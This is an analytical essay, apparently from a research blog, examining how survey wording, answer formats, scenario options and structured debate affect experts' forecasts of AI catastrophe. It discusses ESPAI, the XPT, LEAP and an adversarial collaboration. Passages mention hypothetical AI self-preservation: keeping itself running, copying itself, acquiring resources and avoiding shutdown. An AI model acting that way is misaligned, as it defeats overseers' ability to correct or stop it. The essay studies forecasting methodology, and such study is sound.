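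The 85% of invited researchers who never took the survey are a larger unknown. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent a link to people who declined so they could explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. One worry was that the results would help campaigns to slow AI down. Grace guesses from this that such objections might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks even that is unlikely.

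If 10% of the 2023 non-respondents were objectors who would all have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, about 53% of all the invited researchers would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That majority would disappear if objectors made up about 16% of non-respondents. Two out of twelve volunteers is 17%, just above that threshold, but twelve people are far too few to estimate a percentage from.

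Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suspects that busy senior people often do the same, leaving it to their juniors. Invited researchers with more than 1,000 citations were indeed less likely to take part, at 69% of the average rate. But those who did respond were about as worried as everyone else, with 59% giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share fell below half only among people with 20 or more years in their field, at 48%. Mitchell also objected that the organizers had left out the main AI ethics conferences, a gap that more replies from the chosen venues would not fill.

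The funding by itself seems a weak reason for suspicion. AI Impacts used much of the money it raised for the survey to pay respondents and so attract people who would otherwise not bother. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including none, and response rates before reminders stayed between 8% and 9%. She admits that this was not a careful experiment.

The evidence makes it unlikely that the median was 5% because worried researchers were more likely to take part. But Dietterich objects mainly to the questions, and even a representative sample could give inflated answers to a leading question.

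### What the questions themselves suggest

The survey's results count against one part of his complaint, because assuming HLMI evidently doesn't push estimates above those from the other wordings. Of the four questions about catastrophe, only the overall-impact question requires respondents to assume HLMI, and it has the lowest average and the smallest share of answers at 10% or above.

A survey that described the mechanism in detail, as Van Erven wanted, might well produce more alarming estimates. The loss-of-control version goes a little way toward such a description by naming a general route to disaster, and respondents gave it higher probabilities.

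Adding bias in AI models to the examples of safety research made no detectable difference to researchers' answers, but this result has little bearing on Dietterich's point. All respondents saw "long-term existential risks from AI systems" among the examples, so the new example reduced the emphasis on catastrophe without removing it. Respondents also chose from only five levels of priority, from "much less" to "much more", so their probability estimates could easily change without changing the level they chose.

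Finally, Grace says that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned even as an example. This order is in principle a useful safeguard, because someone who has just thought about deepfakes may see extinction as one concern among many.

The list of "everyday" risks included some extreme ones. The 1,345 people who received it rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve, including AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses, and a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong. Since all eleven scenarios were bad, reading them could make extinction seem remote by comparison, or it could make respondents gloomy and raise their estimates.

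AI Impacts could find out which by comparing the extinction estimates of people who saw the list with those of people who didn't, since it assigned the list at random. Neither the paper nor the FAQ includes this comparison, but the anonymized answers are public, so anyone could make it. Each group would contain about 660 people who answered the AI-advances version, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of three or four percentage points between their averages.

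The same data may allow a second comparison. About half the respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine will try to keep itself running and acquire resources in order to do its task, and that a machine pursuing a badly specified goal may wreck things its designers forgot to mention. Of the 1,322 people who judged the argument, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. The extinction question came at the end, so these people had presumably just read the argument when they answered it. Comparing their estimates with everyone else's would be a small experiment on whether reading an alarming argument shifts expert estimates.

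Without those comparisons, the best available evidence is how answers varied with prior thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who said they had thought about these impacts little or very little gave a median of 5% across the extinction questions, while those who had thought about them a lot or a great deal gave 9%.

Grace argues that the 5% among people who had hardly considered the topic shows that committed worriers didn't produce the headline figure. This is a good answer to the charge of biased participation but a much weaker answer to the charge of leading questions, because questions most easily influence people without a settled view.

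The 9% is more useful here. Researchers who have "thought enough to have my own views", in the words of one option, should be harder to sway with wording, and their estimates are higher. If leading questions were responsible for most of the 5%, we would expect the people with the firmest opinions to give lower estimates than the rest. Even this is uncertain, because worry about AI may have led them to think about it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

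The paper also contains a much starker contrast, but it is unreliable. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. If the 71% were right, the first group's median would be above 10%, but in the next table the median is 5% for both groups.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Researchers answered the 2022 survey between June 12 and August 3 of that year, and the 2023 survey in October. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and two organizations issued public warnings. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers were therefore exposed to a lot of alarming material about their field in a short time.

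| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances, median | 5% | 5% |
| AI advances, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control, median | 10% | 10% |
| Loss of control, mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Overall impact "extremely bad", median | 5% | 5% |
| Overall impact "extremely bad", mean | 14% | 9% |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

The combined forecast date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years over the same period, so researchers were willing to revise their views about AI, but their estimates of the probability of extinction barely changed. The rest of the distribution was as stable as the medians, which can hide movement when they sit on round numbers. In both years, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points for the AI-advances version and 29 for the loss-of-control version. It is therefore also unlikely that the warnings frightened some researchers into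 higher estimates and irritated others into lower ones, because that would have spread the answers out.

The 2022 groups were small, which limits the precision of the comparison. Across the two versions combined, the average estimate fell by 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 points either way. The comparison could have missed a rise of one or two points, but almost certainly not a rise of five.

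The average probability researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the drop in the share giving at least 10% is too large to be chance. Most of the lost probability went to outcomes that were neutral or good on balance, while the average for "extremely good" hardly moved. However, answers to the direct questions about extinction suggest that researchers did not become five points less worried about outcomes like extinction. If they had, those answers should have fallen as well, and a fall of that size is outside the confidence interval.

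A change in the survey may explain the difference instead. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organizers altered the order and flow of the questions between the two rounds. If a different lead-in can lower the average for one question by five points without affecting a closely related one, then the order of questions matters more than a year of public warnings did. This is a guess, and the public data from the 2023 survey would be a good way to test it.

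The pool of respondents also changed. In 2022 AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and in 2023 it added four more venues. To check whether this mattered, Grace and colleagues split the 2023 respondents by where they had published, and found that the two groups' HLMI dates were about three months apart. The published comparison covers only milestone dates, so it doesn't rule out a difference in views about risk. The share of people who finished the survey also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. Both changes could have shifted the answers, but neither explains why one measure of catastrophe fell and the others didn't.

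Even if the two samples matched perfectly, we couldn't conclude that alarming accounts of AI have no effect on experts, because there was no comparison group of researchers who had missed the news. Warnings may have raised estimates while something else lowered them, such as using chatbots that were impressive and mostly harmless. Many researchers had probably heard the main arguments before 2022, so they had little reason to change their estimates.

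Researchers who came to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner did not have to raise their estimates of extinction. The AI-advances and loss-of-control versions of the question have no deadline, and respondents answer the overall-impact question on the assumption that HLMI arrives. A researcher who thinks a shorter wait leaves less time to make AI safe would have reason to worry more, but one who thinks the danger is the same whenever HLMI arrives would not. A change in expected timing should have affected answers to the 100-year version most, but the organizers introduced that version only in 2023.

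Over a longer period, researchers' probability estimates have changed more for extremely good outcomes than for extremely bad ones. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely good one fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. Support for giving AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Most of these changes therefore came before ChatGPT and the open letters.

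AI Impacts also tried surveying the same people twice, over a longer gap. In 2022 it recontacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, and asked those who replied the same questions as before.

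## Percentages, odds and ready-made scenarios

ESPAI reports the risk of extinction as a percentage. An experiment on members of the public suggests that the choice to use percentages could matter far more than the differences in wording between ESPAI's questions. The experiment grew out of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters argued for months about threats to humanity, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

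### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

For comparison, the organizers put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates. The median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both answers fell between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%). In Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, joked that his first thought was that the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

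The organizers then went back to the same people with a different form. It listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants had to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 5% is 1 in 20 and 2% is 1 in 50, the estimates had shrunk by these factors:

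15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000

30,000,000 / 50 = 600,000

In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530.

This can't have been a warranted update. By Bayes' rule, moving from the first answer to the second would take evidence against extinction with a likelihood ratio of about 790,000, and the death rate from lightning is no evidence about extinction. But the public's view of AI's share of the total risk was fairly stable, at 40% by the first pair of medians and 50% by the second. Participants apparently had some idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea of how probable any of them is.

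The cause of the drop is unclear because the organizers changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time. The table shows the median estimates of extinction risk and the two combinations of format and examples that nobody received.

| Answer format | No examples | Examples with known probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not asked |
| "1 in X" | not asked | 1 in 15 million |

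Researchers could test the missing combinations by listing death by lightning as 0.0003% and asking for a percentage, or by asking for "1 in X" with no list of examples. Until someone does, it will be unclear whether the format, the examples or both produced the result.

The format could plausibly matter. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, and they hear "1 in X" odds about lotteries or freak accidents. Tiny percentages are also awkward to write, and a participant would have had to type 0.0000067 to give the second answer on the first form. But *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take odds of 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Anyone who made that mistake in the XPT survey would have typed a larger X to express more worry.

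More direct evidence about the examples comes from a later version, in which the institute removed the rarest ones. Karger says that several participants then chose the lowest probability left on the list. The medians from the original list were also near one of its examples, at 1.5 and 3 times lower than the probability of a newborn becoming president. Some participants may only have meant that extinction is about as unlikely as anything they could think of, and taken the number for that from the list.

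Reference values don't always have this much influence. For *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (2020), DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt collected forecasts of the results of three studies in development economics. They randomly varied whether forecasters saw small or large reference values, whether forecasters typed an answer or moved a slider, and how far the slider extended. The forecasts stayed much the same, except that they were higher with wider sliders. But these forecasters were predicting the effects of economic programs, and the result may not hold for probabilities of one in several million, which people have far less feel for.

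Answering twice may also have contributed by creating a demand effect. A participant who says 5% and then sees a list with examples as rare as 1 in 10 million may conclude that the researchers thought 5% was too high.

### What experts mean by "5%"

If experts are like the graduates, those who gave the median answer of 5% in ESPAI could have meant "very unlikely". Karger gives Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as an example of someone using a percentage this way. By Karger's account, when a New York Times journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said that she had to be an optimist and would lean toward a lower risk. When asked whether that meant zero, she said maybe 15%.

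titotal, who also criticized LEAP's reporting, thinks that many experts do the same. They believe that extinction from AI is extremely unlikely but possible, and they look for a number that feels low. Among percentages, 5% feels low. Next to a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, 1 in 20 feels enormous.

Katja Grace doubts in AI Impacts' FAQ that this is a big problem for ESPAI. She says that if someone's real guess is 0.0001% and they feel they should enter a whole number, they would naturally enter 0 or 1, so it is hard to see how they would get to 5. That is a good answer to the idea that respondents are rounding. It works less well against titotal's explanation, because a number can feel low without being the nearest whole number to what someone believes, as Khan's 15% suggests.

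Grace's next argument is stronger. Many respondents gave much higher answers, such as 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they too meant a minuscule chance. The 2023 results allow a rough check. Among researchers who answered the AI-advances question, the average was 16.2%, and 47% gave at least 10%. The other 53% answered below 10%, so they contributed less than 5.3 percentage points to the average. Counting all their answers as zero would still leave the average above 10%.

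The median would fall to zero, however. So titotal's objection could invalidate the figure that newspapers quote while lowering the average only modestly. For the average to be tiny as well, people who wrote 20% or 50% would also have to have meant something close to zero.

Grace also points out that, to her knowledge, the drop in the XPT survey has been seen only once, and that the lower answers might not be more reliable. She also argues that if examples of rare events led people to lower estimates that they stood by, people who had thought more about AI would have come across such examples and lowered their estimates, but researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers. This seems the weakest of her arguments, since few people thinking about AI look up the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. Someone who has already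 told colleagues "5%" may also be reluctant to change it.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities than the average graduate. titotal agreed that the effect would be smaller but noted that it could be much smaller and still be huge. If the second form reduced superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000.

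Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tested the second form on experts or superforecasters. No such test seems to have appeared since, so the size of the effect among experts is unknown.

### Which form gives better answers

Examples of rare events could make estimates more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer is around 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate, so examples don't always push people toward tiny numbers. But this was one person's guess, and deaths from stings, unlike human extinction, have a known rate.

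For an event with no known rate, an extremely low estimate needs a lot of justification. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. We can write the overall probability as

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

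Suppose an argument implies that the risk is 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which makes the overall risk about 300 times what the argument implies. Few of the graduates can have had an argument about AI reliable enough to support 1 in 30 million. This is a reason not to treat their second answer as what they really believed all along, though it doesn't show that the 2% they gave first was right.

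Asking about an unlikely event may also distort the answer. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023), writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but tend to exaggerate them when asked to think about them. If so, a survey about extinction would produce estimates that are too high, whatever the format. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters can give consistent judgments about such events, and whether it helps to ask if a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one.

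Experts in other fields have had trouble with small probabilities too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get estimates from specialists in cancer of the esophagus. They were uncomfortable marking probabilities on a line labeled only 0, 0.5 and 1, because it gave them so little to go on. The researchers then asked them to imagine a hundred patients with particular characteristics, which they found very hard or even impossible because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. This suggests that expertise in a subject doesn't make someone comfortable with every answer format.

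The best way to compare formats is to use unlikely events whose probabilities are known. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, has led a large experiment of this kind. Karger said in 2024 that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but the team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people and he didn't know whether the result would hold up.

### Three futures for 2030

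*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the answers from the first surveys of the panel, known as LEAP. For one question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one "as best matching the general level of AI progress". Their estimates are mostly between 10% and 60%, so the choice between percentages and odds should matter much less than it would for very small probabilities. The dispute here is about the scenarios offered as options.

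Even the slow scenario includes considerable progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can write a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major-label release. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all five-day software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days.

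In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the slowest scenario describes something close to human-level AI. No scenario covers stagnation or small improvements, and panelists can't choose "none of these". Bouchard argued that the slow scenario is too ambitious to serve as a minimum, noting that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a comparable household robot until mid-2032.

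Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the words "best matching" address this. If AI stagnates, the slow scenario will still be the closest of the three, so a panelist who expects stagnation can predict that everyone will choose it. Murphy also said that shorter lists of scenarios burden respondents less, that other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

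Murphy is right as a matter of logic, because a careful panelist can express any view about the future with these three options, provided that readers take "slow" to mean "slow or slower". But Bouchard's complaint is about psychology. The options may suggest to panelists which futures are reasonable, and someone who would otherwise have expected little progress may then treat the middle scenario as the safe choice.

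An option can influence people's answers even if it turns out to be accurate, so it also doesn't help much to ask whether the slow scenario was realistic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the Mythos preview that METR added to its benchmark in May 2026 could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. The software part of the slow scenario was therefore much closer than many people had assumed a year earlier.

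### Why one version isn't enough

Defenders of the question pointed out that the average expert predicted 28% of the panel would choose slow progress and 23% would choose rapid. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that if panelists had seen the slow scenario as a very high bar, they would have put more weight on it. Bouchard replied that if panelists had put 95% on slow progress, people could have explained that away just as easily by saying the panelists had obviously seen past the framing.

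Bouchard is right that the answers to one version can't settle this, because two explanations fit the same data. Panelists might have said 23% for rapid progress whatever the options were, or they might have said 10% if the list had included stagnation.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving a random half of the panel a second version with a fourth scenario, in which AI barely improves. If "best matching" works as Murphy says, the addition should lower only the slow scenario's share, because any future closest to the moderate or rapid scenario would still be closest to that scenario. If the predictions for moderate and rapid progress also fell, the list of scenarios must have been influencing the answers.

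In November 2025, Murphy wrote that LEAP was including tests of framing and would share more about them later. The institute's account of the eighth round, from spring 2026, includes no results from these tests, and none seem to have been published elsewhere.

Indirect evidence comes from another question in that round, in which panelists spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would be comparable to electricity by 2040 and another 35% to the two levels above that, leaving about 30% for the level of credit cards and everything below it. Experts who expected very little from AI could easily have favored the lowest levels, so it seems unlikely that the three scenarios had kept experts from expressing a widespread expectation of stagnation. Still,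 the scale measures impact by 2040 and the scenarios measure capabilities by 2030, so a moderate anchoring effect could easily go unnoticed.

The report confused predicted vote shares with probabilities, which is a separate problem from anchoring. Murphy at first defended the word "probability" and agreed only to add "best matching". titotal then took up the argument, and by December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the wording.

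The institute asked about the panel because nobody can objectively determine in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count votes and reward panelists who predicted them well. A question in the eighth round keeps this advantage and asks for an actual probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. This answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel, but it is clear what the percentage means.

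### The same scenarios in a survey of economists

A second survey used the same kind of scenarios with more direct questions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public for the probability that each scenario would best match the state of AI in 2030. They collected answers from October 2025 to February 2026. An appendix compares these answers with those from a LEAP round held from February 9 to March 2, 2026. The table shows the medians.

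| Group | Rapid, economists' survey | Rapid, LEAP | Slow, economists' survey | Slow, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 30% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 41% | 26% |
| General public | 19% | 20% | 30% | 28% |

Experts and superforecasters in LEAP leaned toward faster progress, while the public gave nearly the same answers in both surveys. The research team suggests that the two samples may have contained different kinds of people, or that opinions changed between the surveys.

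Timing seems unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. LEAP first asked its question in the summer of 2025, before the economists' survey began, and experts already gave rapid progress an average probability of 23%. In the economists' survey, economists gave it 14% on average and AI experts 16%. For timing to explain the difference, experts would have had to lose confidence in rapid progress during the autumn and regain it by February.

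Differences between the samples are a more plausible explanation. LEAP aimed to recruit leading economists who work on AI, whereas the other survey also included specialists in economic growth and well-known economists from any field. People who have chosen to study AI may expect more from it.

The form of the question could also have contributed, at least to the gap between the economists' survey and LEAP's first round. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 15% chance. She thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and that 10% will choose it by mistake if it doesn't. She should then predict an average vote share of 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1, or 22%, which is close to LEAP's 23%. For slow progress, though, the same assumptions would turn a 38% probability, the average among AI experts in the economists' survey, into a vote share of about 40%, well above LEAP's 28%. The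 form of the question could explain both LEAP figures only if panelists expected their colleagues to recognize progress more readily than they would themselves.

This comparison can't show whether the slow scenario acts as an anchor, because respondents to both surveys read much the same description of it. The average economist in the 2026 survey gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%, which Karger and colleagues cite as evidence that most respondents expect significant advances by 2030. If leaving out an option for stagnation makes people expect more progress, that figure is also too high.

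## Months of argument between specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that test whether long arguments with well-informed opponents change experts' estimates. The first was the XPT, the 2022 tournament, and the second was a smaller follow-up in 2023 that dealt only with AI. The estimates moved very little in both.

### Four months and few changed minds

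The XPT ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters. Over several stages, participants made forecasts, explained them in writing, and tried to persuade their teammates. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the organizers offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting what other participants would forecast.

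The median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives no starting medians for AI but reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants.

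However, the tournament was a fairly weak test of argument. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted calls to discuss disagreements in depth. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them.

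### Eight weeks on one question

The institute designed its follow-up partly to answer such criticisms. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The project ran through April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected them to put the chance above 10%.

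The skeptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Members of the two groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one call with an opponent, in which both had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

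The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Estimate | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
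| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. But the concerned group's median odds of catastrophe, which were 333 times the skeptics' at the start, were still 208 times the skeptics' at the end. The skeptics' median odds rose by a factor of only 1.2, and their mean estimate fell.

Some of this movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited the way governments and the public were responding to AI risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators were starting to pay attention. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more likely, and mentioned a recent public statement by most of the field's leading figures, presumably the Center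 for AI Safety's warning about extinction, which came out just before the project ended. This alarming message seems to have made the expert less worried by showing that people were taking the danger seriously and so had a better chance of avoiding it.

Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed a number only to correct a typing error. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so it can't show how much of the change in either group came from argument.

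### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their view of the long-term risk. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened.

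The crux that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The skeptics' low estimates partly explain why the expected change is so small. In the podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger said that the skeptics gave this finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one:

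0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091%

So she has a 1% chance of becoming ten times as worried and a 99% chance of hardly changing her mind. Rosenberg and colleagues note that, by the same reasoning, someone who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%. A forecaster can therefore be open-minded and still expect only a small update on average.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' top cruxes tended to be about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, while the skeptics' top cruxes tended to be about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group thought they would learn much about the risk of catastrophe from AI's near-term economic effects.

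### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance of a severely bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

Part of the dispute is about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

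The thousand-year question also covered more kinds of harm than the question about 2100, so the longer period can't explain all of the agreement. But a wider definition of disaster doesn't seem to be enough to produce agreement either. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the journal version of the research, reports that the differences shrank as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond.

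The thousand-year totals may be somewhat inflated. Participants considered several separately described outcomes, and people often give an event a higher total probability when they see it broken into parts.

### Why so few people moved

One possible explanation is that participants already knew each other's arguments, as the self-described experts at the Harvard talk may have. This fits the concerned group, who worked on the subject and were chosen partly for their ability to explain it. It fits the skeptics less well. They had taken part in the XPT but learned little from it, if Alexander is right, and they then spent a median of 80 hours on the follow-up.

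By the end, the skeptics understood the case for concern. When asked for the other side's best arguments, they mentioned the difficulty of alignment, the speed of recent progress, and instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay running and gain resources. The concerned group gave a similar list. A summary is only a modest test of understanding, and some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. Still, based on Alexander's explanation, we would expect a clear rise in the skeptics' estimates, and there wasn't one.

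Familiar arguments also can't explain why two well-informed groups disagreed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two rational people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge (both know them, know that the other knows them, and so on), then those estimates must be equal. If someone as careful as you disagrees, that is evidence that you have missed something. People who keep disagreeing must have started from different assumptions, doubt each other's judgment, or fall short of the theorem's ideal of rationality.

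Participants' comments give the most support to the explanation that the two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes extinction within a lifetime very unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out others when they arrived, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. When starting points differ this much, even shared evidence may not bring estimates closer. If both sides saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, an estimate of 0.1% would rise to 0.2% and one of 25% would rise to 40%. Both would have updated correctly, but the gap between them would have grown by about 15 percentage points.

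The two groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned group gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help much with forecasting and wanted real demonstrations. An elegant new argument might therefore barely change the skeptics' estimates.

The two sides also framed the problem differently. Skeptics listed the many things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, whereas one concerned participant thought survival required many things to go right. Suppose there are five independent conditions, each 80% likely to hold. The probability of catastrophe is 33% (0.8⁵) if catastrophe requires all five, but 67% if survival does. Experts may already have such a framing in mind when they answer a survey, and changing the survey's wording might not change it.

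There is less evidence of outright distrust. Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. But participants could be satisfied with the other group and still discount its judgment. One skeptic wrote that the concerned side spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a shift among people they trust as a sign of surprising new information, though they can't rule out conformity.

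Karger and colleagues favor a less flattering explanation for the XPT results, suggesting that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on long-range questions because the outcomes would come too late to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. This pattern is suggestive, but someone could also hold extreme long-range views for good reasons and wrongly assume that others share them.

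The skeptics may also have felt committed to the low estimates they had defended in the XPT before joining the follow-up. But nine of the 11 made a real change to their first answer, and we would expect most of them to have repeated it if they were only protecting those estimates. Some moved up and others moved down, as people might if they were reconsidering the question without finding the other side's case stronger overall.

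The choice of participants limits how far these results apply to other experts. The organizers of the follow-up deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly. In the XPT, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts had probably formed a view of AI risk long before the tournament. A typical machine-learning researcher with no settled opinion might change their estimate much more.

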